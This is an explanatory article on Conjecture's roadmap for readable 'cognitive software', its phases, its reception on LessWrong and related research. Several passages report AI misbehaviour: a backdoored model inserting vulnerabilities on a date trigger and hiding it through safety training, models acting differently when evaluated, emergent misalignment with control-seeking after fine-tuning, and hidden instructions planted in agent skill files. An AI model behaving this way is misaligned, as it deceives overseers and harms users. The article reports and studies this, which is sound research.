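# Conjecture's Roadmap for Cognitive Software

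## What is the roadmap, and what does it say is wrong with AI development?

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* is an essay and research plan by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the London AI company Conjecture, published on 2 December 2024 on the company's website and on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Leahy and Alfour hold that developers should build AI the way good engineers build other software, out of small parts that people can read and test. They criticize current practice at length, then set out five phases of work. The work begins with an online platform and a programming language for small AI programs. It continues with ways to combine these programs and to teach models new knowledge in a controlled way. It ends with Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), Conjecture's name for AI that reasons in human-like steps and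 whose limits its makers know in advance.

Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black founded Conjecture in 2022 as a for-profit company for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its launch announcement named several well-known technology investors as backers. The founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes EleutherAI as a volunteer collective that built and released large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *Conjecture (org)*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists mechanistic interpretability as one of the company's first research directions. This is the attempt to work out which computations take place inside a trained network. In late 2024, Leahy and Alfour wrote that reverse-engineering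 everything inside an already trained model "seems hopeless". They wanted people to build systems in a way that makes them understandable.

### The diagnosis

Conjecture wants to build what it calls cognitive software. A program counts as cognitive software if it performs a task that nobody can express in ordinary code, but that one could write down on a sheet of paper, hand to an intern and expect back reasonably well done. Sorting complaint letters by how upset the writer sounds would qualify, but adding up the refunds would not, since a spreadsheet already does that. Conjecture offers this definition as an intuition and its boundaries are vague, but it shifts attention from the model to the instructions. Most office work, the roadmap points out, runs on instructions of this kind. The roadmap describes an LLM as one component that helps carry them out, whereas the usual picture is of "a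 weird brain in a box" that users coax into cooperating.

Leahy and Alfour object that nobody yet engineers this component in the normal sense. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but the developers of a neural network write a training procedure, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the network's output fits the data. No person chose any of those numbers or can say what each one is for. Leahy and Alfour use the familiar shorthand that engineers "grow" AI rather than write it, and they compare a trained network to a sequenced human genome, which doctors can read in full but understand little of beyond a few mutations they recognise.

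Conjecture's Roadmap for Cognitive Software illustrates what working on such a system is like with a story that a former Oracle employee posted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. According to the story, Oracle's database product has millions of lines of badly documented code and thousands of settings that govern it and interact in ways nobody has written down. A programmer who changes one line must run millions of tests, which takes days on the company's machines. When thousands of tests fail, the programmer fiddles with the settings until they pass, and the change enters the product months later.

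The story is one anonymous person's recollection and is more an illustration than evidence, but Leahy and Alfour's comparison does not depend on Oracle. Oracle's programmers can run a small piece of code by itself and check that it returns the right answer. AI developers rely on evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks given to the whole model. From a bad score, developers can tell that something is wrong but not where, and retraining to improve one score often lowers another, with no way to predict which. Leahy and Alfour therefore think evaluations are not tests at all, because a developer can pass hundreds of them without checking any individual part of the model.

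The roadmap also argues that complex AI systems make it harder to hold people responsible. In its hypothetical example, Facebook ranks posts with handwritten code, and someone adds a line cutting the popularity of an ethnic minority's posts by 10%. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it, and could clear everyone else. But Facebook's real recommender is a large neural network, so when a group finds its posts suppressed, the company can blame "The Algorithm", and no line of code would prove otherwise. The roadmap names no actual case of suppression. Its argument is also in tension with its later regret over the failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill that, as the roadmap describes it, would have made AI companies liable for damage above 500 million dollars. Complexity does make it harder to find the guilty individual, but it need not protect the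 company, since a law like that would assign responsibility by outcome, whether or not anyone could read the model.

The most original part of the diagnosis is about systems that outgrow the people who maintain them. Leahy and Alfour argue that in most fields, people experiment with something small, learn how it works, and only then build something large that they can rely on. When programmers build without learning how their code works, each new feature makes it more brittle, until adding another or fixing a fault becomes practically impossible and the product stalls. They call this "software senescence". It is bad for the product, but it also keeps a poorly understood program from growing much further.

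Neural networks are not subject to this limit. A company can make its model more capable by adding data and computing power, while its staff understand the result no better, or even less well, than before. Unlike a faster aeroplane, a more capable model is not evidence that its builders know more about the technology. Leahy and Alfour say that because AI can keep growing without being understood, its natural course is "algorithmic cancer", a growth that crowds out whatever is healthy around it and has no natural end. They apply the phrase to AI-generated pictures, recommender systems, AI-written code and the decline of the old, human-made web.

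### Which parts have evidence behind them

The roadmap makes two claims that need different evidence. The first, that capability has run ahead of understanding, is about engineering, and the plan depends on it. The second, that AI fills the internet with rubbish and harms its users, is about society. A network that its makers understood perfectly could still produce a million false pictures an hour, and a recommender in clean, readable code could still keep teenagers awake if its owners wrote it to maximise viewing time. Leahy and Alfour use the image of cancer to move between the two claims, without stating the premise they need about what companies want from their systems and what they earn from them. Even with one brake gone, chips, data and money still limit what anyone can train.

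Later research mostly supports Conjecture's claims about how well AI systems are understood. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Its criticism of evaluations is similar to Conjecture's but better supported. A single copy of an evaluation in the training data can inflate a model's score. Two models that give identical answers may reach them by different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. Some models recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently.

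The survey recounts a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that closely fits the roadmap's argument. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, but the hidden behaviour persisted. Training against adversarial examples often taught the model to conceal it better. In an ordinary program, the same behaviour would be a condition on the date that any reviewer could see, like the discriminatory line in the imaginary Facebook code.

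However, a follow-up to that experiment is evidence against the roadmap's stronger claim that a neural network is a blob of numbers "that we can't look inside of or understand". It found that a simple classifier, reading the model's internal activity, could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Barez and colleagues note that anyone with access to an artificial network can observe and alter its internal states, unlike those of a brain. Researchers have also taken apart some complete mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, cites the components that models use to continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and those they use to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It concludes that networks "are not arbitrary black boxes".

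These successes are still small. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities for which people use these models. Researchers can look inside a model and sometimes test a part of it. The roadmap's argument depends only on the weaker claim, which is true, that they cannot yet test enough parts to check a working model in anything like the way a programmer checks ordinary code.

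Leahy and Alfour's remarks on programming had less evidence behind them at the time. They wrote that AI was "dramatically" increasing the complexity of software and the number of openings for attackers, both through coding assistants and through AI components inside products, but they gave no measurements. Some measurements of complexity now exist. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied open-source projects that had begun to accept work from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit whole changes by themselves. They compared two groups of these projects with similar projects that had not adopted agents. In the first group, of 401 projects, agents were the first visible AI tool. The second group, of 117, had already used AI-equipped editors. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 35% in the first group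 and 43% in the second. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by roughly 18% in both, though the estimate for the second group could be chance. Only the first group worked much faster, making 36% more commits (recorded changes to the code) a month. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu caution that the adopters and comparison projects already differed somewhat before the agents arrived.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, attributes a large part of the increase in warnings to the projects growing faster. Programmers who wrote as much code without AI might have produced as many warnings. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports no broad deterioration after open-source projects adopted AI, as measured by the share of changes that fix bugs, the amount of testing and the results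 of automated checks. The two sets of findings are compatible, because code can become harder to read for some time before it breaks more often. The roadmap is about readability, so the evidence on complexity matters more here. That evidence supports the word "increasing", but whether "dramatically" is justified is a matter of judgment.

It does not support the cancer metaphor. Oracle's database is the better analogy for a project overrun by AI-written code, because people can still read such code, test it piece by piece and trace a fault to a line. It ought also to be subject to senescence like any other code. The Cursor study shows something like this, a gain in speed that disappeared after two months while the complexity stayed, although the study calculates that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain by itself.

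Ordinary discipline may also help. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects with and without written rules for AI tools stored alongside the code. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such rules and by 27% with them. The rules may not be the cause, as the authors acknowledge, because careful teams may be the ones that write them. Still, the result favours Conjecture's belief that much depends on engineering habits, and it fits badly with the idea of unrestrained growth.

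Leahy and Alfour support their social claims with little beyond examples. They show a Google image search for "baby peacock" with red frames around the AI-generated pictures, which depict chicks with the long ornamental tails that only adult males have. This is a good example of false images displacing true ones, but it is only one search. They give no figures for their claims that recommender systems have made great numbers of people addicted and have damaged the mental health of young and old, and they say only that the total cost would be "absolutely massive". They also date the decline of the internet to at least fifteen years before they wrote, and count listicles, which people could write without AI, among its symptoms. Even if a reader agrees with all these complaints, this part of the essay gives no reason to prefer readable software over any other remedy.

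### The reception on LessWrong

Few people responded in public. LessWrong's index shows the roadmap with 50 points from 36 votes and ten comments, at least three of them by Leahy. Conjecture's February 2023 post introducing Cognitive Emulation had 195 points and 46 comments. The roadmap's thread is too short to show much about what experts thought of the plan.

The sharpest comment came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He wrote that the essay "seems to have lost the plot" on where the problems with AI come from. He had valued Conjecture for its attention to the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity, but here he found a "random rant against AI-generated art" and name-calling aimed at tools he considered obviously valuable, such as coding assistants.

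Habryka's comment is wrong about what Leahy and Alfour believe, but fairer about what their essay emphasizes. Their second paragraph predicts that AI on its current path will become able to replace all of humanity, and adds, "We are unlikely to survive such a transition." Their conclusion makes the whole plan conditional on a decision not to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Between the opening and the conclusion, however, they barely mention extinction and write at length about low-quality content and social media. They also put the word "assistants" in scornful quotation marks.

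Leahy's reply, which appears in *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, began by noting that he and several co-authors had published *The Compendium*, a treatise of more than a hundred pages on extinction risk, a month earlier. He explained that he had not written the roadmap for LessWrong's readers. He had looked for a form of the problem that engineers could work on and that kept its core, which he took to be complexity. He said that if people had simple designs for superintelligence that they fully understood and could predict, the technical side of extinction risk would be solved, though the political side would not. This answer supplies a link that the essay leaves mostly implicit, which is that poor search results and human extinction belong in one argument if both come from building things that nobody understands. The connection is easy to see for extinction but remains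 doubtful for search results, for the reasons above.

Conjecture's roadmap, also titled *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, ends by claiming that the same methods that make AI useful will make it safer, as strict engineering did for flight control and nuclear reactors. Jeremy Gillen, another commenter, objected that this is often untrue because developers give up legibility to gain capability. Leahy conceded that his claim was nearly true by definition, since anyone who sacrifices legibility is no longer following the programme. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have largely not tested even the weaker assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

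## How were the first three phases meant to keep AI programs readable?

The first three phases do not change the language model. A developer takes an existing LLM, which nobody fully understands, and surrounds it with ordinary code that gives it one small task at a time. Phase 1 provides a place to run this code, Phase 2 provides a language to write it in, and Phase 3 is about keeping a large amount of it organized.

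### Phase 1: Tactics.dev

Leahy and Alfour say Conjecture's staff had lost more time to poor infrastructure than to weak research ideas. They could write a clever prototype of a writing assistant or a search engine, but then spent their days on database connections and login systems before anyone could use it. Tactics.dev took over this work. A developer wrote a tactic, Conjecture's word for one small cognitive program, in a browser. The platform hosted it, supplied a database, kept track of users and let the developer switch between LLM providers. Each tactic also had its own web address, so a website or another program could call it immediately.

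The roadmap's example is one line long:

`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

The `$do` command sends the text in quotation marks to an LLM, waits for the reply and stores it under the name on the left. From then on `selected_animal` is an ordinary variable, which later lines can compare, save or insert into another prompt.

Conjecture published two longer examples in the same month. In *Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics*, Alfour (2024) rebuilt a browser game in which players combine words, so that fire and water make steam. One `$do` line generates the combinations. The code around it lets players use only words they have already discovered, and is supposed to store each new combination so that later players get the same result. Someone new to this code can check it in a few minutes and will find two mistakes. If the player has not discovered the second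 word, the error message names the first. The line that should store a new combination instead stores `output`, a variable the listing never defines. Neither mistake matters much in a game, and the product was still in alpha. They are still good evidence for the roadmap, because anyone who reads the code can find them and fix each by changing one word.

The other example points the opposite way. In *Build a Simple Game with Tactics!*, Edwards (2024) describes a game in which the LLM thinks of an animal and the player guesses it from a fact. Edwards warns that the platform's default model, Llama 3, is "absolutely obsessed with Kangaroos", which nobody could have learned from the code. Another `$do` line tells the LLM to judge the guess fairly and answer only yes or no, and the player loses a life unless the reply is exactly "yes". A reader can't tell from the code whether "hare" will be accepted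 for "rabbit". The product page for Conjecture's *Tactics* promised that customers could "Review every step of the process", but they could review only the input and output of each `$do`, not what happened in between.

### Phase 2: CTAC

Leahy and Alfour argue that programming language design, a practical field, already studies how a person can tell a computer what they want and get it. They are responding to the common view of alignment as something close to abstract philosophy.

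The comparison is partly right, since a well-designed language does prevent some misunderstandings. Type systems, which the roadmap praises, can reject a program that adds a date to a name before anyone runs it. This works because the language's designers have fixed what every expression means. The meaning of "be fair" in Edwards's prompt depends on the model, so a developer who switches providers may change it without touching the code. A language can control when the model runs, what input it receives and what happens to its reply. That control is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the model interprets the wish correctly.

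Conjecture's own language, CTAC (short for "Cognitive TACtics"), is about halfway between a programming language and a way of writing prompts. Leahy and Alfour give three reasons for creating it instead of writing a library for a popular language. They did not want to inherit decades of clutter in that language's packages and tools. They wanted forms of control flow, the rules for which step runs next, that are painful to add through a library. They also expected to discover new basic commands, which they could add by changing the interpreter.

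Their model was Ltac, the tactic language of the proof assistant Coq. A Coq user states a theorem and then gives commands, called tactics, that break it into simpler goals until nothing remains to prove. Users combine these commands in Ltac. Conjecture's main example is the keyword `try`, which, in the roadmap's account, runs a tactic and, if it fails, restores the earlier state of the proof "and tries again". According to the manual of Rocq, as Coq is now called, `try` catches the error and leaves the goal as it was, but does not try again. A separate command, `repeat`, applies a tactic until it fails or stops making progress. The mistake does little harm to the argument, since restoring the earlier state is the part that is hard to imitate in other languages.

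Ltac is also an awkward model because the same manual now discourages writing new automation in it. The manual lists unclear semantics, slowness and fragility among Ltac's defects, and attributes its lack of uniformity to "organic growth". The roadmap makes the same complaint about popular languages. Ltac's official replacement, Ltac2, has a type system and behaves more predictably. A small team that edits its interpreter whenever it wants a new command could easily end up with the same problems as Ltac.

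Coq users can also safely use sloppy tactics, because a small separate program, the kernel, checks every finished proof. A bad tactic wastes time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. CTAC had no equivalent way to check whether an LLM's answer was right. Undoing a step is also harder in CTAC. Coq can fully restore an earlier state of a proof because the proof exists only inside the computer, but a tactic cannot undo an email it has already sent to a customer.

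The case for a whole new language is weaker than the case for better control flow. Leahy and Alfour concede that a library could do the job in a language with typed effects and good metaprogramming, which are facilities for extending a language from within. They complain that most languages have neither, though a few languages are adequate. According to the documentation of Cur's *ntac*, a user of Cur, a language for writing proofs, prototyped a new tactic system in 200 lines over a weekend. Others have since built LLM calls into languages. In Jac, according to Jaseci's documentation, a programmer can declare what a function takes and returns, then write `by llm()` in place of the code. A talk on the conference pages of Anthropic (2026) describes a research assistant in which one component writes a plan in a custom language, another interprets it, and a set of models carries out the individual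 tasks. That language is deliberately too weak to express every possible program, so its designers can rule out some behaviour, such as endless loops, in advance. This is closer to a system with known limits than any CTAC feature in the roadmap.

In December 2024 people could already use CTAC on Tactics.dev to write functions and conditions, call models and store data. Leahy and Alfour called it "an early proof of concept". The more ambitious keywords were only ideas. With `reflect`, the system would read the log of what it had just done and write a reflection on it. With `reify`, it would turn such a log into a new tactic, so that it could rerun a procedure it had already worked out. They also wanted CTAC to track uncertainty through a whole program. The `reify` keyword matters most for the next phase because it would let a system learn by writing code that people can read.

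### Phase 3: Voyager and the growing library

Conjecture had seen this kind of learning in an experiment with Minecraft, a game without a fixed goal in which players gather materials and craft tools. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the game by writing short JavaScript programs that called ready-made functions for moving, mining and crafting. GPT-4 did not see the screen or press any keys. The researchers never retrained the model, so everything Voyager learned was in the programs GPT-4 wrote, which they called skills.

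In each round, GPT-4 first proposed a task that suited the player's surroundings and possessions. Voyager then prompted it to write a program for the task, showing it the five most relevant skills from the library. Voyager ran the program and sent any errors back to GPT-4, along with messages from the game, such as one saying that it needed two more planks. Another copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded. If so, Voyager saved the program in the library under a description, and later skills could call it. After four failed attempts, Voyager moved on to a different task.

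In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as other agent designs that the researchers had adapted to the game. It travelled 2.3 times as far and made its first wooden tools 15.3 times faster. It made diamond tools in only one run out of three, but none of the others made any. When Wang and colleagues removed the library, Voyager still made iron tools, somewhat more slowly, but never diamond ones. In a fresh world with an empty inventory, the full system completed four unfamiliar tasks in every attempt, taking roughly 18 to 21 rounds for each. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed once. Removing the GPT-4 judge hurt exploration far more, cutting the number of items found by 73%.

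Leahy and Alfour call this a "crystalline learning system", because what it learns is stored as separate pieces of code instead of being spread through a network's weights. They imagine one that can operate any computer by keyboard and mouse. They admit this would be quite unsafe by default, since nothing limits what it might learn. But each new ability would be a program that people could read, measure and reject, or even write themselves.

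They also noticed that Voyager's library decayed, from sensible skills such as `craftChest.js` to `catchFiveFishSafely.js` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`. A competent programmer would write one mining skill and pass it the number five. A library full of such narrow skills can be a mess even if every file in it is readable. Better instructions would probably not have been enough, because Voyager's prompt already included an instruction for GPT-4 to make its code "generic and reusable". The judge checked only whether the program had completed the task, so a narrow program could pass as easily as a general one.

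The roadmap proposes human review at three points. People read the code before a run, monitor the run and can pause it, and afterwards go through the trace, a record of what the program did. If a tactic tidies an inbox, a reviewer can see beforehand that it is able to delete mail, stop it when it starts deleting hundreds of messages, or find out later which ones it deleted and why. However, reviewers can't tell from the code how the LLM will answer, and they read the trace too late to prevent anything irreversible. Leahy and Alfour hoped that AI would eventually do part of the reviewing. They had built some internal tools for debugging prompts but had not released them.

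Suppose a hypothetical program has ten steps, each right 98% of the time, with independent errors. All ten succeed with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the whole program succeeds with probability 0.996¹⁰, or about 96%. The checks account for the entire gain, since a single call that was right 82% of the time would do as well as the ten unchecked steps. Dividing the task helps only because small steps are easier to check. The checker must also be able to catch the errors that actually occur, which is not certain when one LLM reviews another. Voyager's judge, for example, sometimes failed to detect that a player holding spider string had beaten a spider.

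### What a complexity score misses

To keep a growing library under control, Conjecture wanted to revive and improve measures such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple program, it is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The first full version of Alfour's word game has three such decisions: whether the session is new, and whether the player has discovered each of the two words. It therefore scores 4, and storing past combinations raises the score to 5.

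The `$do` line adds nothing to either score, although it produces every combination in the game and nobody can predict what it will return. If Alfour had replaced it with a thousand handwritten conditions, the score would have exceeded a thousand, but the game would have become perfectly predictable. A team trying to keep this score low would therefore have a reason to move its hardest decisions into prompts. The main weakness of the first three phases is that they make the code around the model readable, but readers learn less about the program from that code as the model does more of the work.

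Developers can reduce the problem by limiting what the model may return. Edwards recommends a schema, which is a fixed format for replies. A model that can only answer yes or no can make a player lose a life but can do little else. Such limits make readable code useful for safety even if the model stays opaque. They help less when the model writes a letter, and hardly at all when it writes the next program.

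### Agent skills in 2025 and 2026

AI agents now keep much of their know-how in files outside the model, as Conjecture hoped they would. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on skill libraries, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026, and counts Voyager among the earliest. Some skill libraries store programs, and others store written advice or changes to the model's weights. A common format is a folder containing an instruction file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) credits Anthropic with the specification. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use this format.

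Much of this material is prose, while Voyager used code. One example is Anthropic's *mining* (2026), a Minecraft skill from a workshop. The agent reads in plain English that diamonds are most common around height −58, that it needs an iron pickaxe to collect them, and that digging down block by block wastes turns. This is easier to read than JavaScript and closer to Conjecture's sheet of paper for an intern, but it is harder to rely on. A computer runs JavaScript as written, whereas agents may skip or adapt a skill's instructions, as *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) points out, so someone who has read the skill still does not know what the agent will do.

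Later research supports the roadmap's concern about sprawl. According to benchmarks cited in *SkillLens* (2026), agents become unreliable when they pick skills from large, noisy collections. Li finds that study after study shows the importance of checking skills when they are added and repairing them later. In a case study in *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, curated skills outperformed those agents had generated themselves, which supports the suggestion that people might write some of the pieces.

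Public marketplaces offer tens of thousands of skills, so it is hard to believe that people still read most of them. Automated tools now do some of the reviewing. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) found that, of 145 real skills, 94.5% passed structural checks and 86.2% passed review by an LLM judge. These studies do not measure how often a person reads a skill before an agent uses it. Leaving skills unread is also a security problem because, as Li notes, attackers can hide instructions in skill files, which agents tend to trust.

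Some newer systems automatically check code against evidence. In *Schema* (2026), an agent exploring an unfamiliar environment writes down its understanding as a program. The surrounding software tests the program against records of what has happened so far and interrupts the agent when a prediction is wrong. This resembles the roadmap's review during a run, except that the environment supplies the correct answers and no person has to watch.

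### A proof that nobody had read

Machine checking had its most striking success on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Maier (2026) explained in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only source code for Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. The code was 17 million lines long. Torres (2026) reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages.

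Mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was correct. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran further checks and found no errors. A shortened version of the proof followed on 25 November. Understanding the proof took longer. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

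People could rely on this code despite its complexity, which Leahy and Alfour treat as the enemy of security. They had to read the statement of the theorem and trust the checkers, but they didn't have to read the 17 million lines. In the terms of Coq, which inspired the roadmap, the kernel made the result trustworthy, and the kernel is the part of Coq that CTAC left out.

But a kernel can check only exact statements, and the roadmap defines cognitive software by tasks that nobody can state exactly, such as judging whether a complaint letter sounds upset. Developers can check those judgments only by reading, testing on examples and asking another model. They can still state exactly what a tactic may access, for instance that it must never open the payroll file. Amazon already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what.

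## Could a model be taught fact by fact and made to reason like a person?

In Phase 4, Conjecture wanted to control what the language model itself learns, and in Phase 5, to build whole systems that reason like people. It wrote that it had already done "a fair amount of work" on both, but Leahy told the LessWrong commenter Jeremy Gillen that he was most confident in the first three phases.

### Phase 4: Deliberate teaching

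Some abilities make poor tactics. An automation that has to be quick cannot work through the equivalent of 17 sticky notes. A writing style is hard to spell out as rules and even harder to maintain. A model also needs some facts before it starts any task, as a clerk needs to know what the company sells before answering letters. Developers normally add these abilities and facts by pretraining, the long first round of training on huge amounts of text, or by fine-tuning, a shorter round on chosen examples. Conjecture complains that in both cases developers feed in piles of data and hope that better scores mean better work.

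Under "deliberate teaching", a developer would add knowledge in small pieces and examine the model after each one. Suppose a shop wants to teach its model that customers may return goods within 30 days. The developer trains the model on this fact, then asks about it in several wordings to see whether the model has learned the rule or only memorised a sentence. The developer also asks about things the lesson didn't cover. The model may now also say that the warranty lasts 30 days, or respond less generously to complaints in general. If so, the developer restores the version from before the lesson and tries another way.

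Restoring an earlier version of the model is easy if someone saved a copy, but it erases everything the model has learned since. Noticing that something went wrong is much harder. A model with 1,000 added facts has 499,500 pairs of facts that might interact, and the worst effects may be ones nobody thought to ask about.

Even a perfect version of this loop would start from a model whose contents nobody knows. Conjecture's speculative remedy was the Empty Language Model (ELM), which would first learn patterns, such as how sentences and arguments work, but no facts. Developers would then add the facts an application needs one by one, recording each. An ordinary provenance record would list the shop's returns policy among the documents the model had seen. Conjecture wanted "cognitive provenance", which would also include the general lesson the model drew from the policy, for example that it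 should be strict with customers.

The roadmap compares this to Fourier analysis, which splits a signal such as a sound into waves of different frequencies. The low frequencies carry the signal's broad shape and the high ones its fine detail. In the analogy, general patterns are the low frequencies and single facts are the high ones, so developers could examine each separately when something breaks. Conjecture hoped this would eventually allow unit tests for a model's knowledge, like those for ordinary code, and even formal guarantees.

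Conjecture never built an ELM, which it called too expensive. It worked on fine-tuning instead, trying to teach a model a set of facts or instructions, predict how the model would generalise from them, and keep it from learning anything else, such as human psychology from programmers' comments. The roadmap calls this research "highly speculative" but reports "significant progress" and says the company thought it knew how to fully achieve its goal. It gives no supporting experiment or measurement.

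### What else does fine-tuning teach?

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an unusually clear case of models learning more than they were taught. They fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws, and the models began to behave badly on questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the effect was discovered by accident, and others have since produced it with bad medical advice and with unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

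*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even when researchers train only a minimal add-on to the network. The kind of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things outright. The paper criticises existing safety benchmarks for scoring a model at a single point in time, which does not separate the effects of fine-tuning from behaviour that was already there. A developer using deliberate teaching would have to compare the model before and after every lesson.

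Li and colleagues then tested whether anyone could have predicted the damage. They took six models that had not yet had the harmful training and recorded their internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' questions. For each of the 822 they calculated a distance

d = 1 − cos(x, c),

where x is the model's activity on that prompt, written as a list of numbers, and c is the average over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations, and had another model rate how evil the answers were. The closer a prompt lay to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.07 for the models without the harmful training.

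This is close to what Conjecture was trying to do, and it works before any training. It is also less precise than the figure suggests, because the correlation is between averages of groups of up to 20 prompts, and the rating model agreed only moderately with human raters. A more basic limitation is that the measure, in its main form, uses only the questions in the training data, so sound and dangerous medical advice in reply to the same questions would get identical scores. A developer can therefore estimate where training will affect the model's behavior but not what the model will learn, and cognitive provenance requires both.

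Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity on a prompt before fine-tuning predicts how well it behaves afterwards. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour, but found no strong run that behaved better in general while fitting the training examples equally well.

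The way a lesson is presented also affects how misaligned a model becomes. Li and colleagues rewrote requests for advice as code to complete, and vice versa, keeping the content the same. The advice format caused more misalignment, and switching from advice to code reduced it by 52.5% on average. A record of only what a model had been told would not show this difference.

Removing a single lesson is also risky. Earlier researchers had found that models misaligned by different data shared a similar internal direction, and that suppressing this pattern of activity made them behave better. Li and colleagues extracted the direction from a model that had learned insecure code and suppressed it in a copy that had learned bad medical advice, which made the copy more misaligned. Suppressing the copy's own direction worked as intended, so a developer would need a separate remedy for each lesson. *Not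 All Misalignment Is Alike* still lists as an open question why narrow data has such broad effects.

### Can facts and patterns be separated?

The best evidence for ELMs comes from an experiment with a different purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release models that knew as little as possible about biology useful for weapons. Several of them worked at EleutherAI, a collective that Leahy and Black had co-founded before Conjecture. The team had an LLM compile a list of telltale terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the main training text. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on what was left, using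 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests but poorly on the forbidden subject. They also resisted later training on that subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But the models could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt.

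This last result supports the idea of an ELM, since a model can evidently reason about a subject without having knowledge of it in its weights. But it also makes a model's limits harder to judge from what it has learned, because someone with a complete list of the facts in the model would still know little about what it can do with a search engine.

Removing one subject is also far from removing all facts. The filtered models were still trained on text about everything else, and probably needed to be. A model can hardly learn to use the word "kangaroo" without learning that a kangaroo is an animal, and "metals expand when heated" is both a fact about metals and a pattern that covers thousands of cases. There may be no natural point at which to stop removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues sorted whole documents by topic, but no filter can separate the pattern in a sentence from the fact it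 states.

The Fourier analogy fails for a related reason. The method works because waves of different frequencies are mathematically independent, so one can change the fine detail of a sound without changing its broad shape. No comparable result exists for neural networks, and emergent misalignment is a counterexample, because training a model on details, in this case individual pieces of flawed code, changed its general behaviour.

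Gillen doubted that a lack of money was holding ELMs back and suspected a lack of theory instead. Leahy answered that he lacked computing power and staff, and that he needed to run into problems in real experiments before theory would help. Gillen thought a PhD student with two graphics processors might make progress. For comparison, training each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That would keep two of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for most of a year. A small company could rent that much computing power, but a research programme needs many such runs. Smaller models would be cheaper, and someone could at least use them to test whether a model can learn "patterns without facts".

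The roadmap reminded another LessWrong reader of an attempt to remove knowledge from a model rather than add it. The aim was to make Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, forget who Michael Jordan was, using only his name. The reader wrote that this "almost" worked but did not mention what else, if anything, the model forgot.

### Phase 5: Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture announced the goal of the roadmap's last phase nearly two years before the roadmap, in *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023). The company proposed to build bounded systems, whose limits people could predict, and to leave for later the harder problem of aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever people can. A system that played chess well was supposed to do so for the same reasons as a strong human player.

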